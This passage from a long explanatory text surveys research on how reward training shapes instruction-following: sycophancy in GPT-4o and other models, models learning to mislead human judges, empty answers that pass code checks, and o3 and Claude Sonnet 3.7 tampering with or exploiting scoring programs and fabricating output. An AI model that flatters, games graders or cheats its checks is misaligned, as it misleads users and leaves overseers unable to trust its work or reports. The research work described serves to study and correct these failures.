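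Another language model can do the rating more cheaply, and developers may give this AI judge a scoring guide or a set of written principles. The reward is then the judge's approval. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus write scoring guides for 20 admirable-sounding values. The guide for "social harmony" rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong", which nobody had asked for.

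The researchers then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with judges that followed these guides, and repeated the training with guides that favored the opposite of each value. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to show the values agreed with users when they shouldn't have 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for the models trained to show the opposites. The rate was higher in the first group for all 20 values. But the researchers had picked values likely to cause trouble, and 20 randomly chosen values produced differences in both directions. An AI judge can evidently teach a model to agree too readily, but the effect was small even under conditions chosen to bring it out.

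### Sycophancy

*Sycophancy* is agreeing with or flattering a user against the facts or good judgment. It is a failure to follow instructions whenever the user evidently wants an honest answer. Someone who asks whether a flawed business plan makes sense, and is told that it is brilliant, gets a reply to the literal question but not the honest assessment they wanted.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, three days after finishing its release. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI first explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

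OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that ChatGPT users give to responses. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Tests before release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' reactions.

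A small calculation shows how adding one reward could have such a visible effect. Suppose the main reward is 1 point higher for a candid answer than for a flattering one, the thumbs reward is 1 point higher for the flattering one, and the model starts out equally likely to give either. If the main reward has a weight of 0.6 and the thumbs reward 0.4, the candid answer scores 0.2 higher overall. With $\beta=0.1$, the model flatters 12% of the time. If the weights are swapped, it flatters 88% of the time. These numbers are invented, but any policy close to the optimum will be sensitive in this way when two rewards nearly cancel.

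The same arithmetic applies to a slight bias among raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three large collections of human preferences. When two responses differed in how much they agreed with the user, people chose the one that agreed more about 59% of the time in two collections and 52% in the third. If 59% of raters prefer agreement on some prompt, the reward difference is about 0.36. A model that initially agrees 20% of the time would agree 26% of the time after training at $\beta=1$, but 90% at $\beta=0.1$.

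Bhattacharjee and colleagues interpret their figures as weakening the simple claim that human feedback teaches models to flatter, since raters' preference for agreeable answers was small and often strongest where the user was right. This is a fair correction, but an average can hide prompts on which raters strongly favor the wrong answer, and the optimum depends on the rewards for each prompt. When users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers, made mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, the more agreeable answer won by 23 percentage points, whereas it lost by 2 points in a collection designed to represent people in five countries.

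To measure the bias on each prompt, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, generated 64 responses that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the responses that agreed scored higher on average. They then had a model produce several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of responses grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favored agreement and fell on the rest. Optimizing the reward therefore often reduces sycophancy, and whether training makes a model more sycophantic overall depends on the mix of prompts. In their comparison, a model was more sycophantic after PPO training than before.

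They also conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers, because that person may share the mistake. ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come from users judging answers to their own prompts, whereas InstructGPT's contractors mostly rated responses to other people's prompts. Nobody seems to have tested the conjecture directly, but it would help explain why the thumbs ratings did so much damage.

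### How common sycophancy is in 2026

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The Decoder describes a case from the study in which someone asked whether it was all right to leave trash hanging on a tree in a park with no bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their trash home, while GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable". In experiments with 2,405 participants, even one conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility for their part in a conflict.

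Agreement isn't always a fault, so a good measure of sycophancy must first establish whether the user is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages containing claims that needed correction or qualification, and had an AI grader judge whether each response supplied it. The grader matched people's verdicts about 92% of the time. Across 14 models, the share of responses that wrongly agreed ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. The models included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, which newer versions have since replaced. This range suggests that training on feedback doesn't inevitably produce high rates of sycophancy.

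Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised the rate in every model, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. The models also agreed 34.2% of the time with people who signaled that they didn't want to hear objections, compared with 14.0% for people who seemed open to disagreement.

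These rates are for finished models, which have been through several kinds of training. To find out where sycophancy comes from, *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models, from freshly pretrained ones to final releases, on multiple-choice questions. The paper compared how far a suggestion shifted a model's preference between answers with how strongly the model had favored its own answer. If the correct answer leads a wrong one by 3 in log-odds, a suggestion that shifts the log-odds by 2 toward the wrong one leaves the model's answer unchanged, but the same suggestion overturns a lead of 1. So a model that changes its answer less often may just have been more confident to begin with.

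Every pretrained model already gave weight to a claim in the prompt, and more if it came from a professor than from someone described as usually wrong. Models can learn this without being rewarded for approval, since trusting professors is a sensible thing to learn from text. However, when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," pretrained models mostly kept their answers, while every later version abandoned its answers more often than the pretrained model it came from.

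Some of those later versions had learned only from examples, without preference training, so rewards for approval can't be the whole cause. But developers often have existing models write these examples, which may pass on habits that came from such rewards. When the objection named another answer, most of the later versions gave up strongly held answers almost as readily as weakly held ones. If they had treated the objection as evidence, they should have kept their strongly held answers more often.

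### More persuasive without being more correct

Besides exploiting a rater's liking for agreement, as in sycophancy, a model might exploit the limits of what a rater can check. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained one model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write short programs. They paid people to judge the results, allowing three minutes for an answer and ten for a program.

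| What the training rewarded | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs that people approved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers, by a reward model made for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Answers, by a general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, for passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The trained models fabricated more convincing evidence for wrong answers and wrote programs that were harder to read. One faulty program written after training passed every test the human judges tried but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. A program from before training, also faulty, passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the first test a judge wrote. In the programming case, the reward came from code that imitated how people check programs, so it wasn't strictly human feedback.

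*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports serious problems in the code for the story questions. The code cut the stories from about 5,000 tokens to 482, leaving too little to answer at least 86% of the questions. The reward model never received the story, so it could only judge whether an argument sounded good. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model learned to answer with the same letter about 98% of the time.

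They then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they kept the newer model but made the same cuts to the story again, accuracy stayed close to chance and the reward hacking still didn't return, so the missing text can't be the full explanation either. They had the resources to fix only one of the three cases, and they did not repeat the study with human judges.

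Chandna and colleagues' LessWrong version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original researchers. They point out that cutting long inputs short is common in popular training software, and say they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document.

The result is therefore conditional. If neither the model nor its judge can work out the right answer, the reward can only strengthen whatever makes an answer sound right. Wen and colleagues didn't show that this is the normal outcome of RLHF, and when the full story was available, being correct was the easiest way to score well. The condition becomes more likely to hold as people ask for work that takes hours to verify.

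### Helping or seeking approval

RLHF may give a model a real disposition to help, which goes wrong where raters were biased or careless. This record would also fit a disposition to seek approval, which usually looks like help because people usually approve of being helped.

InstructGPT's success is not evidence for one reading over the other. The 85% figure measures approval, so both readings predict it. Both also predict the French story, since a rater would have liked it. Even a model with almost no sycophancy fits both, because its developer has presumably been penalizing flattery, and a model that seeks approval would stop flattering if it expected flattery to lower its score.

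Models readily agree with people who don't want objections, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that human raters also favored agreement more when the user seemed closed to disagreement. The models' behavior therefore need not come from seeking approval. A model could learn a habit of agreeing with people who sound certain without forming any expectation about how they will react. Such a habit would be closer to instruction neglect than to either helping or seeking approval, and it may explain a good deal of sycophancy. Yao and colleagues' finding that models start to give way after training on examples alone also supports this explanation.

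In ordinary chat, models have most likely learned a tendency to do what people ask, along with habits that slightly biased feedback has strengthened. Little of the evidence requires assuming that models predict how their raters will judge them. This doesn't rule out approval-seeking in more capable models, and the o3 snapshot in the odd-number example did reason about its grader.

An experimenter could separate the readings by keeping the user's message fixed and changing only what the model believes about the rater, as in Højmark and colleagues' test for reward-seeking. A model that agrees out of habit or is trying to help should give the same answer whatever the rater likes, while one that seeks approval should change its answer.

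Varying how much the rater can check would also help. Researchers could ask a model to summarize a long contract and tell it either that a lawyer will compare the summary with the contract or that a busy manager will only skim the summary. A helpful model might reasonably write more simply for the manager, but it shouldn't make more mistakes. If its errors increase only where the reader won't notice them, then it was being accurate because the reader might check.

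A more natural case arises in long tasks. Suppose a model has delivered a financial analysis, the user has praised it, and the model then finds a mistake in it while working on something else. The user would clearly want to know. But if raters have tended to mark down responses that admit mistakes, and nobody else is likely to find this one, the model can only lose approval by mentioning it.

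## Rewarding compliance with instructions that a program can check

If a user asks for a reply with exactly five numbers in it, a few lines of code can check whether the model complied, and flattery doesn't affect the result as it can with a human rater. BabyAI restricts its whole language so that one program can interpret every command. Researchers who train language models can instead leave the request in ordinary English and attach a few conditions that code can check. The model is then rewarded for complying with an instruction, so if a coded reward can teach a model to follow instructions, we would expect it to work here.

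### From a test to a reward

This approach began as a way to test models. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, introduced IFEval, a set of 541 prompts that combine requests with 25 types of checkable instruction, such as a minimum word count or a ban on commas. They preferred code because human raters are slow and expensive, AI judges make mistakes, and nobody can say exactly when a reply meets an instruction like "write with a funny tone". But even a simple check can wrongly fail a reply. If a model is told to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" and puts the sentence in bold, a plain text match fails it because of the asterisks. IFEval therefore also reports a looser score that ignores such formatting.

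*Tulu 3* (2024) used the same kind of check in training and named the method *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). It covered mathematics problems with known answers as well as about 15,000 prompts with constraints. A common version of the reward for constraints pays the fraction that the response satisfies:

$$r_{\text{ver}} = \frac{v_1 + v_2 + \dots + v_n}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of constraints, and $v_i$ is 1 if the response passes the code's check for constraint $i$ and 0 otherwise. A response that meets two of three constraints gets a reward of 0.67.

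Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, suspected that models had learned IFEval's 25 types of constraint rather than a general skill. They wrote IFBench, a test with 300 prompts and 58 new types of constraint, on which leading models of the time scored below 50%. They also wrote 29 separate types for training. After RLVR, an 8-billion-parameter Tülu model rose from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench, so some of what it learned carried over to unfamiliar constraints.

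But the same model fell from 33.5 to 21.3 on AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares answers to general requests. In one transcript, the user asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit, and required an answer of at least 972 words that included "shoulder" and "interview". The response was a long string of the required keywords in bold and did not mention prices.

### Five numbers and no explanation

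Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* by scoring each response twice. Code checked whether the response satisfied the constraints, and an AI judge rated from 1 to 10 how well it answered the request.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large open model, answered one request with a full explanation when it was given no constraint, and three AI judges gave the answer an average quality score of 9.33. The researchers then required the response to include exactly five numbers. The model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which passed the check but averaged 2.00 for quality. Someone who asks for an explanation with five numbers in it evidently still wants the explanation, so this reply meets the constraint but satisfies almost none of the spirit of the request.

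Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to identify what the reward leaves out. Write $x$ for the request, $c$ for its constraints and $y$ for a response. The probability that $y$ is the right kind of response to the request and its constraints together is

$$p(y \mid x, c) = K \times p(c \mid x, y) \times p(y \mid x)$$

The factor $K$ is the same for every response, so the best response maximizes

$$\log p(c \mid x, y) + \log p(y \mid x)$$

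The first term is high when the response satisfies the constraints, and the second is high when the response is a likely answer to the request without them. Suppose a real explanation containing five numbers is 1,000 times more likely than "No. 0 1 2 3 4" as an answer to the request. Bayes' rule then favors the explanation by 1,000 to 1, but the code gives both responses a reward of 1.

A tie like this does harm mainly because the shorter response is easier to get right. If each sentence has a 5% chance of including a stray number, a 20-sentence explanation has a 36% chance of containing none, while a one-sentence reply has a 95% chance. Short replies therefore earn more on average, and training makes them more common.

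Yoon and colleagues trained small open models: Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without step-by-step reasoning, and Tülu 3 8B. They used about 95,000 training prompts with one to five constraints each. On IFBench, average constraint satisfaction rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, while average response quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96. Quality fell most on prompts with constraints about individual words, which had been the hardest for the models to satisfy. Responses to those prompts also became much shorter.

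In one of these prompts, the user asked what a piece of code does and told the model not to repeat any word more than five times. Before training, the model explained the code in three sentences, satisfied the constraint and scored 7 for quality. After training, it answered only "config", which also satisfied the constraint but scored 1 for quality.

The formula for penalized training in the previous section doesn't predict this. For any one prompt, it multiplies the probability of every fully compliant answer by the same factor, so training shouldn't have changed how common the three-sentence explanation was relative to "config". The most likely reason for the change is that the same network handles every prompt, so a tendency to answer briefly, which increased reward on prompts with difficult constraints, spread to prompts where the model had already been doing well.

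### Rewarding a likely answer

An obvious repair is to put the missing term back. Yoon and colleagues kept a frozen copy of the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and used it to measure how likely each response was as an answer to the request alone:

$$\ell(y; x) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability of the response's tokens. When the researchers gave a bonus that grew with $\ell$, the model learned to repeat itself. Once a phrase has appeared a few times, a language model can predict the next repetition almost perfectly, so each repetition raises the average. For example, if a response has 50 tokens that average −1.5 and the model adds 150 repeated tokens that average −0.1, the overall average rises to −0.45, even though the added tokens give the reader no new information.

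Their correction, called CALIF, treats likelihood as a range to stay within. Before training, the starting model answers each prompt once with the constraints and once without them. The likelihood of the first answer sets a lower bound $\ell_0$ and that of the second sets an upper bound $\ell_1$. The reward then depends on which of three regions a new response falls in:

$$r = \begin{cases} r_{\text{ver}} & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0 \\ r_{\text{ver}} + \alpha & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \text{ and } r_{\text{ver}} > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } \ell > \ell_1 \end{cases}$$

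with $\alpha = 0.1$. A response in the middle region that satisfies no constraint earns nothing. Below the lower bound, a response may be answering the request worse than the starting model did, so it gets no bonus. Above the upper bound, it is more predictable than an ordinary answer with no constraints to satisfy, which suggests repetition.

The results for Qwen3-1.7B show what each part contributes:

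| Reward | Constraints satisfied | Quality | Average log-likelihood | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 22.22% | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Code check only | 41.44% | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Code check plus direct likelihood bonus | 36.78% | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.00% | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.67% | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |
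| CALIF | 28.78% | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

Across all five configurations, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction to 34.64% and left quality at 4.59, slightly above where it started. It also improved on the starting models in 40 of 45 comparisons on three other instruction-following benchmarks, while the code check alone did so in only 14. Penalizing the model more for drifting from its starting point didn't work nearly as well. When the penalty was strong enough to preserve Qwen3-1.7B's quality, constraint satisfaction improved by less than one point.

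CALIF reduces the advantage of an empty answer but doesn't remove it. On a prompt with one constraint, an empty answer that always passes still earns 1. A real answer earns 1.1 when it passes, so it has to pass more than 91% of the time to earn more on average. CALIF probably works as well as it does because the training algorithm, GRPO, compares several responses to the same prompt and rescales their rewards by how much they vary. When all the responses pass, the bonus alone determines which ones the update strengthens. This would explain why a bonus of only 0.001 preserved quality in the smallest model.

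The likelihood term also doesn't distinguish true answers from typical ones. A common misconception may be a very likely answer to a question, so CALIF is better suited to preserving a model's existing quality than to improving it.

### Adding a judge to the code

A judge that reads the response can check things that neither code nor likelihood can. In *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025), code checks length, format and keywords, while a language model, QwQ-32B, checks requirements about style and content. Each gives a score of 0 or 1, and the reward is the average. The researchers built their 22,000 training instructions partly by having a model list constraints that existing responses already met, which made impossible combinations less likely.

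This raised an early version of Tülu 3 from 68.4% to 84.5% on IFEval. Its AlpacaEval score also rose, from 7.9 to 22.0, whereas the score of Pyatkin and colleagues' model had fallen on that test. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Peng and colleagues started from a model with less prior training and so more room to improve. Their second model's AlpacaEval score fell slightly, from 16.6 to 15.5.

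Training with only the code checks reached 74.7% on IFEval, but code couldn't check about 78% of the constraints in the data, so that version left most of each instruction unchecked. With only the judge, rewards rose faster during training than with both, but IFEval scores were lower. Peng and colleagues suggest that a judge may be easier to exploit, as the research on AI judges and learned rewards would lead us to expect.

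CALIF's main practical advantage is that it needs no second model. When Yoon and colleagues replaced its likelihood bonus with a bonus from a 30-billion-parameter judge, Tülu 3 8B scored a little higher for quality (5.43 against 5.23) but satisfied fewer constraints (26.89% against 29.78%). The judge used the same scoring instructions as the final evaluation, which probably helped the model's quality score. Judging also took about 180 seconds per batch, roughly 80% of the training time.

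### Whether the decline is real

Yoon and colleagues' quality scores are biased against obedience. The judge rates each response against the request with the constraints removed, and its instructions favor depth and creativity. If a user wants a one-word answer, a model that complies will score badly. Some of IFBench's constraints require the model not to answer the request, such as "Only output this sentence here, ignore all other requests". An obedient response to that would presumably score close to 1.

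The training constraints include similar ones, which tell the model to copy the request and not answer it. So some of the training directly rewarded models for leaving requests unanswered, as those constraints required. This may have contributed to the decline, but none of the experiments separates its effect from that of the missing likelihood term.

In their most useful check, Yoon and colleagues looked only at prompts where a model satisfied the constraints both before and after training. Quality on these prompts still fell by 1.26 points. The constraints can't have forced the decline, because the model had already satisfied them with a better answer before training. Under CALIF, quality on the corresponding prompts was essentially unchanged.

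Answer length also provides evidence, and it doesn't depend on an AI judge. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on Pyatkin and colleagues' constraints. The median length of its answers fell from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 training steps and to 18 after 390. When asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution, with no word repeated more than four times, the model answered "China" and earned the full reward.

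Goldstein and colleagues then trained the same model on a different set of tasks, where most of the reward depended on what each section of a document had to cover. The median answer stayed above 380 words. Longer answers were to be expected because the tasks asked for whole documents, but these answers didn't collapse during training as the earlier ones had. The AI judge that checked the content requirements was lenient. In a separate comparison, it accepted 45 of the 78 responses that people had rejected. Even a lenient check on content seems to be enough to keep one-word answers from earning much reward.

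*IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) used trap prompts to test for empty compliance. One asks for a blog post title in double angle brackets, like `<<title>>`, and a fixed rule catches any model that returns the placeholder itself. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on code checks alone fell for up to 66% of the traps. In a fuller version of the training, adding an AI check on whether the response fulfilled the user's intent reduced the rate from 14.53% to 7.60%. The traps are designed to tempt models, so these rates don't show how often users would get such answers. But a version without the intent check fell for many traps and still scored 90.0% on IFEval, so a high score on that benchmark is poor evidence that a model does what people ask.

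### Larger models

All the models in these training experiments are small compared with the leading chatbots. For larger models, Yoon and colleagues' evidence is mainly a correlation: among leading models from several companies, those that satisfied more of IFBench's constraints tended to answer the requests less well. Differences in training could explain this, but so could the scoring. A model that puts more weight on satisfying an awkward constraint will lose points with this judge, however its developer trained it.

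OLMo 3, a family of open models, gives a better comparison because its developers released versions from before and after RLVR. In all three pairs, constraint satisfaction rose after RLVR and quality fell. The training also included other tasks, so the reward for constraints may not be the only cause.

The experiments on small models show that rewarding only the constraints can teach a model to neglect the request. The same thing plausibly happens in larger models, but nobody has isolated the effect there.

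DeepSeek V4 Pro's five-number reply is also unrepresentative of its general behavior. In Goldstein and colleagues' benchmark, the model averaged 0.94 out of 1 on documents where the prompt stated what each section should cover, so it can evidently meet content requirements when someone writes them down. But people leave most such requirements unwritten. For example, someone who asks for a book chapter is unlikely to specify that it should be longer than one word.

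## Whether training for task scores weakens obedience

Developers also use checkable rewards to make models better at mathematics and programming. The checking code compares the final answer with a stored one, or runs tests, and ignores everything else the user asked for. If someone asks for a solution in Chinese and the model gives a correct one in English, the reward is still 1.

The habit of answering in the requested language might still weaken, because the same parameters are used for every task, but this reward doesn't push the habit in any particular direction.

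Training on task scores can teach a model to disobey instructions not to cheat. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt passes the tests 2% of the time, while an attempt to trick the tests works 50% of the time. A model that tries a trick in one attempt out of 100 then gets about a fifth of its rewards by cheating. If the task is impossible to do honestly, it gets all of them that way. Each of those rewards makes cheating more likely, even if the prompt forbade it. We therefore expect training on task scores to have weak and mixed effects on obedience to instructions that the checker doesn't test, and a much stronger effect where breaking an instruction raises the score.

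### Mathematics problems with conditions attached

*Reasoning models* are language models that work through a problem in writing before they answer. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 23 open reasoning models follow instructions while doing mathematics. Its benchmark, MathIF, has 420 problems, from primary-school arithmetic to competition questions. Each problem comes with one, two or three conditions that code can check, such as avoiding commas, answering only in Chinese or ending with an exact phrase. The best model, Qwen3-14B, met all the conditions on 50.71% of the problems.

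The models complied more often on the easiest problems than on competition questions, and less often when their reasoning was long. Fu and colleagues conclude that models which reason better often obey less, but their comparison of the 23 models doesn't support this. The share of problems a model solved without any conditions has a correlation of about +0.77 with the share on which it met every condition, so the models that were better at math were generally more obedient. Larger and more thoroughly trained models are probably better at both. The link between long reasoning and lower compliance is also hard to interpret, because hard problems make models reason for longer.

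The more useful evidence comes from experiments that started from the same model and trained it in different ways. Four small Qwen models copied worked solutions from a stronger model, learned by reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers, or did one and then the other. The table gives the share of MathIF problems on which each model met every condition:

| Starting model | Before training | Copying | Copying, then reward | Reward alone |
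|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.00% | 7.86% | 7.86% | 9.52% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.95% | 7.86% | 7.62% | 10.48% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.28% | 7.86% | 7.14% | 8.33% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.76% | 8.09% | 8.57% | 7.85% |

Rewarding correct answers lowered compliance in all four models while making them much better at mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B's average on a set of mathematics benchmarks, for example, rose from 13.59% to 28.39%. But three of the four declines in compliance amount to only between two and eight problems, since one percentage point in this table is about four problems.

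Copying weakened obedience more than the reward did in three of the models, even though copying involves no reward. Adding the reward after copying made almost no difference. Obedience also had little room to fall, because none of the models initially met every condition more than 16% of the time.

Fu and colleagues then varied how long a model could reason during training. They rewarded a 1.5-billion-parameter model for correct answers but gave no reward for responses over a length limit. Compliance started at 17.14%, then rose to 19.05% with a limit of 1,000 tokens and fell to 14.29% with a limit of 8,000. The model's math score started at 36.13%, then fell to 28.73% with the short limit and rose to 39.82% with the long one. Each change in compliance again amounts to only about ten problems, but the results suggest that a reward for correct answers harms obedience mainly when it also encourages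 long reasoning.

### Higher average compliance, but more hopeless prompts

Later work complicates the claim that mathematics training makes models less obedient. In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) rewarded two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for correct answers to mathematics problems. They then gave the models ordinary instruction-following prompts and sampled 32 responses to each. On IFEval, the average success rate of Qwen3-8B-Base rose by 6.5 percentage points, but the share of prompts with at least one successful response fell by 9.8 points. The other model showed the same pattern, and so did both models on IFBench.

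Both changes can happen at once if training makes a model more consistent. If a model succeeds 10% of the time on each of 100 prompts, about 97 of them will produce at least one success in 32 tries. If training then makes the model succeed every time on 20 of the prompts and never on the other 80, its average doubles to 20%, but only 20 prompts now produce any success.

This can make later training harder, because a reward can't do much to strengthen behavior that rarely occurs, as with the two-cue robot when its cues conflict. A developer who trains for mathematics first and plans to reward instruction-following afterwards may find that the model never follows some kinds of instruction correctly, so it never earns a reward for them. When Wei and colleagues trained a model in that order, its average compliance improved, but it lost much of its new mathematical skill. When they kept the model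 close to its earlier behavior, it retained the mathematics, but its compliance improved much less.

On MathIF, mathematics training raised the share of correct answers from 35.9% to 47.2%, but compliance with the conditions in the prompt barely changed, from 25.0% to 25.3%. This is about what we would expect from a reward that ignores those conditions.

Fu and colleagues also took the rarity of answers that were both correct and compliant as a sign that models sacrifice one for the other. But such answers would be rare even if the two were unrelated. If correctness and compliance were independent in Wei and colleagues' trained model, 47.2% × 25.3% = 11.9% of its answers would have both. The actual figure was 11.8%. These figures show no sign of a general conflict between solving a problem and obeying the person who set it, though an average over many prompts could hide trade-offs on particular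 ones, and each configuration had only a single training run.

### Losing track of an instruction

Long reasoning might weaken obedience simply because the instruction is so far back in the text. Fu and colleagues tested this by repeating the instruction's conditions at the end of the model's reasoning, just before it answered. Qwen3-32B then met all the conditions on 59.29% of problems, up from 43.81%, but it solved 63.81% of the problems, down from 70.00%.

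The reminder contained no new information and no new reason to obey. The simplest explanation for the improvement is *forgetting*, meaning that the model could still read the instruction but the instruction no longer had enough influence on the answer. A model that trains on problems without conditions gets no practice at following a condition through thousands of words of reasoning, and it earns full reward without that skill.

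*When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect without any retraining. It tested 15 models with and without step-by-step reasoning, and found that reasoning can make a model worse at following instructions. Each model was compared with itself, so training can't explain the difference. When the models reasoned first, their internal attention to the constraints, a measure of how much they draw on that part of the text, was weaker. One effective remedy was to let a classifier decide which prompts the model should reason about.

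People can also give instructions about the reasoning itself, such as to use a certain language or stay under a certain length. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested six kinds of such instruction on open models including GPT-OSS, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1. Every model followed them in less than 25% of its reasoning, and compliance fell as the tasks got harder. A checker that scores only the final answer doesn't reward a model for following these instructions, and Wei and colleagues' mathematics training barely affected compliance on this benchmark either (23.9% before, 23.5% after).

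These figures are out of date for the strongest models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, includes a different test of the same ability. GPT-6 Astra followed instructions about its reasoning 60.9% of the time when that reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, compared with 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. When told to think about anything except the question, it described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly. OpenAI considers this ability partly a drawback, because a model that can control what its reasoning looks like is harder to monitor.

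### Breaking an instruction knowingly

A reminder should help a model that has forgotten what the user asked, but it should help much less with *disregard*, where the model can tell what the user wants and does something else.

The clearest early case comes from *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, published in June 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. OpenAI's o3 sometimes got impossibly high scores on programming and AI research tasks by interfering with the scoring or getting hold of the answer used to check its work. An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on a large set of general tasks, and more than 43 times as often on a set of research tasks. METR suggests this may be because o3 could read the whole scoring program on the research tasks, though those tasks may also have been harder.

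After o3 produced one of these plans, METR asked it whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks, o3 reliably thought that its cheating was what the user wanted, so disregard for the user's intention doesn't explain every case. METR also left one task out of its results because the models might have forgotten a rule about which operations they could use.

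METR then added one of four instructions to the prompt for a single task and ran each version 20 times, counting how often o3's first response described a plan to cheat. Telling o3 to use the intended method, not to cheat, or not to reward hack made almost no difference, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists whose research had real-world consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs.

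With only twenty runs, METR could easily have missed the effect of an instruction that lowered the true rate from 70% to 50%. METR also asked about the user's intention only after o3 had made its plan, so o3 may not have considered it before then. o3 may also have treated the task as a puzzle that allowed unconventional solutions, although that is harder to believe when o3 was told not to cheat. Still, o3 responded to a direct prohibition quite differently from how Qwen3-32B responded to a reminder, and forgetting can't easily explain the difference.

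METR's explanation is that its tasks look more like the ones on which companies train models to get high scores than the conversations in which they train models to comply. If so, o3 may have learned both to follow instructions and to seek high scores, and which it does could depend on the setting. People who did METR's tasks could earn more money for a better score, yet METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way to o3.

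### Cheating before and after reinforcement learning

METR's results don't include o3 from before its reinforcement learning, so they can't show that this training made it cheat. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, compared four open models from before and after such training. They built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its user or developer wouldn't want. In one, the model has to meet a sales quota, but there aren't enough valid sales. In another, it has to complete several tasks, but the file describing one of them is empty. In a third, it has to write a program that passes a set of tests, but one of the tests checks for the wrong output.

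All four models cheated more after reinforcement learning, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. Cheating rose by an average of 43% in settings that didn't involve coding, and by 301%, to about four times its earlier level, in those that did.

We would expect this pattern if models learn to cheat where cheating is rewarded, because these models were trained on many coding problems scored by programs. But Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues couldn't inspect the training, so they don't know whether the models had been rewarded for similar tricks or whether reinforcement learning had given them a general style of reasoning that makes cheating more likely.

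Some of the increase may also reflect greater skill, since some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough to cheat in the setting with the empty file. The comparisons also don't isolate the effect of checkable rewards, because some of the models were trained against reward models as well. OLMo 3 had the smallest increase, 32%, and its "before" version had already been trained on the written reasoning of two models that had been through reinforcement learning. A company's own training mixture could produce a larger or smaller effect, but all four cases showed an increase.

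An excerpt from the empty-file setting shows that forgetting has little to do with some of this behavior. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was supposed to summarize an article but found the file empty. It then read the scoring program, saw that the program checked only the answer's format, and made up a summary.

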